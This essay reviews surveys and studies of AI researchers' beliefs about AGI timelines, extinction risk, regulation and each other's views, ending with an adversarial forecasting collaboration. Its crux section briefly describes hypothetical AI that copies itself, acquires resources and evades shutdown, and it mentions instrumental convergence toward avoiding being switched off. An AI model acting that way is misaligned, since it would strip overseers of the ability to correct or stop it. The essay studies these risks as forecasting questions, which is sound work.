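Some of the AI Impacts results show how much the answers depend on how a question is asked. Grace's team asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines could do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The two events sound nearly identical, and the team doesn't know why the dates are about seventy years apart. Even for tasks alone, the 50% date was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

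The questions on extinction had a similar problem. One version asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and another asked for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the question about control. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the same gap had appeared in 2022. Perhaps the mention of control gave people a specific scenario to imagine.

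Wording can have much larger effects. Grace's team cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers may be harder to sway than college graduates, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still too small to read much into.

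The same caution applies to the change over time. The median on the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. The share of respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in 2024. This suggests a modest shift that took the share just past half, which was enough to move the median to 10%.

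The definition of disaster matters even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These estimates are higher than the median of 5% for extinction, but "catastrophic" here included less severe outcomes, such as a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A bad enough cyberattack could cause that loss without killing anyone.

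Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The organizers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from who was asked.

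Researchers who answer surveys also select themselves, and it isn't obvious which way this skews the results. Grace's team found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, so if those people are also more willing to respond, the averages are too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Because at least 85% of the people invited did not respond, either bias could be substantial.

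### What researchers want done

**Pace.** In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. Of all respondents, 38.4% preferred faster progress (22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster"), 26.9% preferred the current speed, and 34.7% preferred slower progress (29.9% "somewhat slower" and 4.8% "much slower"). In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The share preferring slower progress had not grown, but the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

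The question was about the speed of progress, so the even split in the answers doesn't show that researchers are evenly divided on a pause. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the most common objection to a pause, which is that careful companies would stop and careless ones wouldn't. Respondents were also asked which speed they would welcome, not whether governments should impose it. A researcher could hope for slower progress and still oppose every bill meant to bring it about. Someone who likes the current speed could support a rule that stops a company after its model fails a safety test.

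A newer survey is too small to show whether opinion has moved since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that nearly 40% thought developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half supported slowing *or stopping* frontier development. This is probably the same survey. If so, the higher figure includes the people who chose to stop, and the same answers could support either headline. The timing may also have affected the answers. Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace only weeks earlier, on 12 September, according to SMARTmania's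 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Researchers agree much more about safety research. In 2023, 70% of AI Impacts respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, and 72% thought so in December 2024. The definition was broad, covering any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, from making algorithms easier to interpret to policy research on public benefits. Grace's team gave some respondents a version that also mentioned work on bias, and the answers barely changed. This suggests that support for "safety research" isn't confined to people who have extinction in mind, though people tend to support more of something when the question doesn't mention its cost.

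**Training data.** When O'Donovan's team asked about something closer to an actual rule, only one in four researchers thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies to either get the creator's explicit permission or offer a way to opt out. Among academic researchers, 47% supported explicit permission, compared with 43% of those in industry, a gap too small for the team to treat as a real difference. In a separate survey of the British public, 37% supported explicit permission, but a quarter said they didn't know, compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

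In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, the ethics researchers demanded that companies disclose their training data and complained of data theft. The London result suggests that the wider field, including researchers in industry, sympathizes with them. The result is also unusually informative because the question specified who would do what. But the question didn't cover what would happen to models that companies had already trained, or what penalty a company would face.

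Two thirds of the London respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be "held responsible for the real-world impacts" of what they make. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise assigned the greatest responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But the London survey's phrase "the people who create AI systems" might mean a company, its executives or the engineer who wrote the code, and "responsible" is as vague as "accountability" was in the reply to the pause letter. The London team's earlier report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that the public would assign responsibility for safe use differently from the researchers.

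Most London respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source", a position that many safety advocates reject. The team left "open-source" undefined because researchers dispute its meaning. Some respondents may have been thinking of published code, and others of open weights, which let anyone run and modify the model. People who agreed with the statement could therefore disagree about a law on open weights.

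Almost all the London researchers thought it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups of people, and women felt this more strongly than men. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, which compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public, addressed regulation more directly. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarize it, both groups wanted more regulation, even though 56% of the experts and only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Experts can evidently be optimistic about AI and still want more rules for it. But "more regulation" could mean a labeling requirement or a licensing agency, and these have different opponents.

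The London team's open answers have the same problem on a smaller scale. About 4% of them concerned regulation, and that category included both people who feared too little regulation and people who feared too much.

### Where groups of researchers differ

Field's survey allows a direct comparison between safety researchers and others. These are the average ratings for four of its statements, where 5 means strong agreement:

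| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

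The sample had only about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, so differences of a few tenths mean nothing. The gaps of 1.7 and 2 points on whether people overstate the risks are much harder to attribute to chance. All three groups agreed that researchers should concern themselves with those risks. None thought that safety work wastes time, and industry researchers rejected that idea at least as firmly as safety researchers did. In this small sample, the groups disagreed much more about how dangerous AI is than about whether the danger is worth working on.

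Researchers' views differed less by employer in London. Those at companies were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI, and a little more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. They agreed with academics about training data and considering the effects on different groups. Women were more likely than men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%).

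Believing that AGI is inevitable clearly doesn't put a researcher on the side of caution. About half of the London respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The believers were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Different people may hold these two views, since 95% of the believers had some other main worry.

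Field offers a possible explanation. In his sample, people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves (3.4 on average), and people who wanted nobody ever to build it tended to disagree (1.8). If this holds more widely, views on speed depend less on whether researchers expect AGI than on whether they expect to be able to control it. His respondents knew much less about safety researchers' arguments than about ordinary machine learning, so some of them may have been considering the question for the first time.

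### Statements that are too easy to accept

An older and smaller survey found the highest levels of agreement on policy. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society to rate statements about what AGI laboratories should do. Fifty-one people answered, of whom 98% agreed that the laboratories should assess a model's risks before deploying it and 78% agreed that they should register large training runs in advance.

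This sort of number, which people often use to claim that experts have reached a consensus, deserves some suspicion. The team chose whom to invite and looked for expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the group was unlikely to include researchers who think AGI is a fantasy. Fifty-one people also can't represent a field in which AI Impacts found 20,000 recent authors at six venues.

The word "should" makes agreement even easier. Someone who agrees that laboratories *should* assess risks may want a law or a voluntary standard, or may simply consider it good practice. An assessment could take an afternoon or a year, and the company might be free to ignore the result. A respondent is unlikely to want companies to skip the assessment altogether, so 98% agreement is weak evidence of how any of them would vote on a bill. Registration is a more definite requirement, and support for it was twenty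 points lower. The two measures differ in other ways, so the extra detail may not explain the drop, but it probably had some effect.

Other surveys contain statements of the same kind. O'Donovan's team cites a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. That option is hard to oppose because nobody argues for an unacceptable profile. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but a safety advocate who quoted only the 77% would be counting as supporters quite a few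 people who think the risks are generally overstated.

A question about risk assessments would better show where people disagree if it described a specific rule, such as: "Before a company releases a model that cost more than $100 million to train, a government-approved auditor must test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. If it can, the company may not release it until the auditor is satisfied that the safeguards work. The rule starts next January and expires after five years unless the legislature renews it." Some of the people who agreed in 2023 would accept this rule, and others would object to the threshold, the auditor or the power to block a release.

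None of these surveys asked both safety advocates and other researchers about a rule as complete as that. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited 93 safety and ethics researchers, mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which attracts technical safety researchers as well as people who work on ethics and governance. But its questions were about methods for research with human participants. A new survey could send half a dozen questions about complete rules to the same mailing list and to a random sample of conference authors.

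## What each group believes about the other

A survey about complete rules could also ask each group to guess how the other will answer. This guess is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. The survey team can check it against the other group's actual answers.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70% of safety advocates and 50% of other researchers support a rule on testing. The advocates guess that only 15% of the researchers support it, and the researchers guess that 95% of the advocates do. The real gap is 20 points, but the advocates believe it is 55 and the researchers believe it is 45. More than half of the gap each side perceives comes from misjudging the other.

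Two surveys of people who work in AI, from 2022 and 2024, asked respondents to predict the views of their own community. The results show how well members of a community know each other's views, but they are only weak evidence of how well AI researchers and safety advocates understand each other.

### How well researchers know their own field

David Chalmers, who devised the test for verbal disputes, had earlier surveyed philosophers with David Bourget. They suspected that the received wisdom in a field often reflects what most of its members think the majority believes. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They analyzed answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues within three years, about 5% of those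 who qualified. For each statement, respondents said whether they agreed or disagreed, with no neutral option. They then predicted what share of qualifying authors would agree by choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the team averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| Statement, shortened | Average prediction | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
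| The field should use more insights from related sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Ethics and scientific progress can conflict | 59% | 74% |
| Releasing a system that people can easily misuse is unethical | 57% | 59% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling by 30 points, the largest error in the survey. They also overestimated how inclined their colleagues were to treat ethics as a technical problem. Their predictions were more accurate on the most public controversies. About 58% thought AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents had predicted a nearly even split.

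About 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems. The average prediction was close to that, even though 31% of respondents had guessed that no more than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. Others must have guessed too high, offsetting these errors.

If everyone picked a range at random, the average prediction would be 50%, so NLP researchers who predicted 47% on average could have thought the field was evenly split or could have had no idea. The scaling result shows that they didn't know how few of their colleagues believed in scaling, but it is weaker evidence that they were convinced many did. The few people who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 20.9 points.

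The respondents were disproportionately American, and 37% of them had found the survey through Twitter, so some people who guessed wrong about this sample may still have been right about the field. Michael and colleagues checked this for the statement on related sciences. Academics agreed with it more than people in industry did, but even in industry 68% agreed, well above the predicted 53%. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so the 17% is probably a poor guide to what the field thinks of scaling now.

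In 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems the right goals. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most of them didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Most also rejected the idea that alignment and more capable AI are mutually exclusive goals, but expected the community to accept it. The company's longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

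Outsiders often caricature safety researchers as pessimists who think AGI is imminent and see all progress as a threat. In 2024, many safety researchers apparently believed something similar about one another. They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, perhaps because they read each other's research more often than they hear each other's forecasts.

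These errors are harder to measure than those in the NLP survey. Berg and colleagues asked how much respondents agreed with statements of the form "I think the community believes X", not what percentage of the community believed X. If 40% of alignment researchers expected AGI within five years, it isn't obvious whether a respondent was wrong to somewhat agree that "the community" expected it. The team also recruited nearly everyone through LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length.

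A community's views also depend on who belongs to it. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Only about a quarter agreed that causes concerned with the far future should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that over 40% would. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic suggested that the company had reached less committed members, who care less about such causes. The company answered that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged, and that their predictions looked more like the results of a 2020 survey. If so, respondents may have been describing the community as it was before its views changed.

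The term "AI safety community" is even looser. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety*, another post on that forum, distinguished several clusters, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause, and people around Anthropic, who are more favorable to racing. An average across these clusters may not describe any of them. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reported that people had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood, and described a plan to compare the answers of 15 alignment researchers with those of forum readers.

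### What each side thinks the other has misunderstood

Katja Grace (2017) asked machine learning researchers how much of people's concern about future AI was due to misunderstandings of AI research. Most of the 118 who answered thought misunderstandings played a large part, and 74 described them. The most common complaint, in her paraphrase, was that outsiders see a few impressive examples, don't realize that these are a large fraction of what AI can do, and so think general AI is much closer than it is.

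Grace tentatively accepted the correction about the technology, but she suspected that the researchers had misdiagnosed the disagreement. She said she had a weak impression that many researchers assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, and so infer that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. But a worried person may expect it just as late as they do and think that the preparations will take decades. Oren Etzioni's survey-based reply to Nick Bostrom in 2016 fits this description well.

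People who assume that a safety advocate expects very capable AI within years are probably wrong less often now, because many advocates do expect it. But the AE Studio result suggests that by 2024 even safety researchers were overestimating how many advocates held this view.

Safety researchers complain in turn that their critics haven't read the literature. Field asked his 111 experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. For "scalable oversight", ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The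 safety researchers, for their part, were somewhat less familiar with harder machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields.

The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with safety terms. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

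Field thinks some of the skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, not from disagreement with its premises. But the skepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people avoid subjects they consider baseless. Most people who reject astrology, for example, don't know its terminology, and learning it wouldn't change their minds.

The correlation fits both readings, but the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample explain part of it. They know these terms from their jobs, and most chose those jobs because they were worried about AI. Only about 25 people in the whole sample knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn AI off. If the 25 included all the safety researchers and none of them agreed, then roughly a quarter of the other 15 or so did, which is still below 41% but based on very few people.

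Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each participant a short passage, chosen at random, and asked for their views before and after reading it. The passages included Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

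If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, one might expect larger shifts in opinion. Field took the small shifts as a sign of robust worldviews, which seems hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the skeptics mostly lack information. But an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read can't substitute for knowing the literature. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each of the four passages, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. To test whether skepticism comes from lack of information or from robust worldviews, someone could offer a full course on AI safety to a random half of a group of skeptical researchers and survey everyone a year later.

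### Separate networks, and a word they share

People can form mistaken beliefs about a group because they rarely work with anyone in it. Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442, and linked authors who had written together.

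In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half would have, so the separation is considerable. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the groups is included in each group's figure but counted only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration counted was within one group or between the two. The 51% of authors whose work mixes both vocabularies must therefore have been left out of the count or assigned to a group.

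For the most quoted result, Roytburg and Miller paired safety researchers with ethics researchers and looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each pair. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains, and the best-connected 1% were on 58.0%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few central people.

The paper's own control test makes this result much less striking. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random among the same researchers, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. In almost any scientific network, a few people who write with many others link most of the rest, and the divide between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points. Distances between researchers also make the divide look less striking. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared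 with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

Even a wide gap between co-authorship networks would be weak evidence of disagreement about policy. Co-authorship depends heavily on methods, departments and conferences. Cardiologists and lung specialists mostly write papers within their own specialties, yet both support restrictions on smoking. Some researchers also have reasons to keep their distance. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that counts how many papers name Black communities, cautions against reading its findings as a case for absorbing research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms.

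The safety side of this network is also much broader than the safety advocates. Its keywords include "testing", "explainability" and "AI robustness", which cover a lot of ordinary engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) shows how ordinary much of this work is. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, and sorted the 383 that met their criteria into eight types of risk. The largest category was noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images or mislabeled data. The smallest was undesirable behavior, which includes AI that resists correction and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

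Critics who think AI safety research is mainly about extinction are wrong about the peer-reviewed literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that this belief discourages people from joining the field and makes those who reject the forecasts of extinction resist safety measures. Someone could oppose a requirement for robustness tests, for example, just because it has "safety" in the title.

The review's search method makes its result somewhat predictable, though. It looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is bound to match papers about noisy data. It left out most unpublished papers, as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. The critic may have been talking about the people who write there. It would help to number the two senses of "safety", as Chalmers does with disputed words, using "safety-1" for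 the engineering and "safety-2" for the movement. The review describes safety-1 well, but the critic may object to safety-2, and a count of papers can't show what that movement wants from legislators.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Each camp also has a complaint about the other's work. According to Roytburg and Miller, some safety researchers think that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on. Ethics researchers often complain that AI safety is a distraction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, advised readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

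The best test so far supports the safety advocates, at least as far as the public is concerned. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

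The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, and hardly changed in the third once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. These results don't fit the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about existential risk means less about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

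In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to replicate the earlier ones, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. This time, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The lower rating in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, though a small effect of this kind remains possible.

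Participants could give every risk the top score, so the ratings didn't force them to choose between risks. Legislative committees and foundations do have to choose, because they have limited hearings and fixed budgets. If a foundation moves a million dollars from research on bias to research on extinction, work on bias loses that money no matter how worried the public remains about it. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to five headlines, while the complaint is about years of coverage and lobbying.

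*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim but do not settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can neglect documented harms. To test for these effects, someone could count grants, committee hearings and enforcement staff before and after extinction became a popular subject, and compare the changes with those in a field that had no such debate. Even then, new money for research on extinction may come from donors who would never have paid for work on bias.

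### When people understand each other and still disagree

A disagreement can be real even when a survey finds that people badly misjudge each other's views. In the NLP survey, the 17% who believed in scaling really did disagree with the other 83%, however common people thought that belief was. On regulation, people guessed the field's opinion about right on average, and the field was still split 41 to 59.

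Accurate information about the other group's views can even make the disagreement look larger. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, while only about a third of the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys preferred slower progress. The questions were too different for the size of the gap to mean much. But a conference author who assumed that alignment researchers only wanted more research funding would discover a policy disagreement by learning their actual views.

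To test whether a misperception affects policy views, the team could show a random half of its respondents the other group's actual answers, then ask everyone about the rule again. If support changes only among people who saw the answers, their mistaken beliefs were part of the reason for their position. If it doesn't change, those beliefs probably weren't what kept people from supporting the rule, though they may have made the debate more hostile.

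## Tracing disagreement to forecasts, and seeing which policies it affects

Two people who understand a rule and each other's views may still disagree about it because their forecasts differ. They can compare their numbers, and each can say what evidence would change theirs.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this in 2023 with people who disagreed about how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

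### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The year before, the institute had run a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the two hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. The institute therefore organized an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

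The team recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them. Because the team chose people who disagreed, and most of the skeptics weren't AI researchers, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how far apart AI researchers and safety advocates are in general.

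In April and May 2023 the participants argued on the project's forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarize each other's views and then look for evidence that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

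Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse of civilization that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Forecast | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
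| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so they did not clearly become more worried. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. However, three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to anything the skeptics had told them. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures, probably the May 2023 statement on extinction risk.

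Small shifts like these aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, which asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some of those scholars could learn from their own new studies, while the participants in 2023 mostly had each other's arguments.

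### How the study scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the matter in dispute. The participants and the team came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely a "yes" was, and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if the answer turned out to be yes. The team could then work out the forecast after a "no", because the two possibilities have to average out to the person's forecast today:

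risk now = (chance of yes × risk after yes) + (chance of no × risk after no)

In an example from the study, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened, which implies that she would lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. This was a relatively good crux by the study's standards, but learning the answer would give Alice only about 2% of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

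To score how much a crux would reduce disagreement, the team paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, forming 121 pairs. For each pair, it compared the current disagreement with the disagreement expected once the answer to the crux was known. The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can spread copies of themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median pair for this question was a skeptic and a concerned participant whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

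| Estimate | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael differ on how likely a yes is, so the team combined their estimates into a single chance of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today. The study reports a slightly lower 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Either way, the best question these people found in eight weeks would leave about 95% of their disagreement.

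A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected convergence comes from a no, which would reassure Yael and bring Yael's view closer to Blake's.

The effect is so small partly because a low estimate limits how much someone can expect to raise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR reported these abilities, but gave such a report only a 1% chance. Another reason is that events before 2030 can reveal only so much about 2100. The participants may also have missed better questions.

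Results varied a lot between pairs. The METR question would close 23% of the gap between two other participants, Flint and Riley, while a few pairs could expect to disagree more after learning the answer. The METR question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and in-depth versions together.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most if superforecasters became much more worried, and concerned participants would learn most if several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate in response to those researchers, so the answer to that question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%.

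### Four explanations for the gap

Most of the evidence from Rosenberg and colleagues' study suggests that the groups had not simply misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave for itself. For example, both sides' lists of skeptical arguments included the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-life evidence for the theory.

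The match wasn't perfect, though. The concerned group argued that human survival requires many things to go right, but the skeptics' account of the concerned position left this out, as a commenter noticed on the forum post where Rosenberg and colleagues summarized the study. Some participants also thought that the other group misunderstood them. The study calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

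The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but the crux scores show that learning what happens by then would remove little of their disagreement about 2100.

Differences in longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

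The team then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in those thousand years | 30% | 40% |

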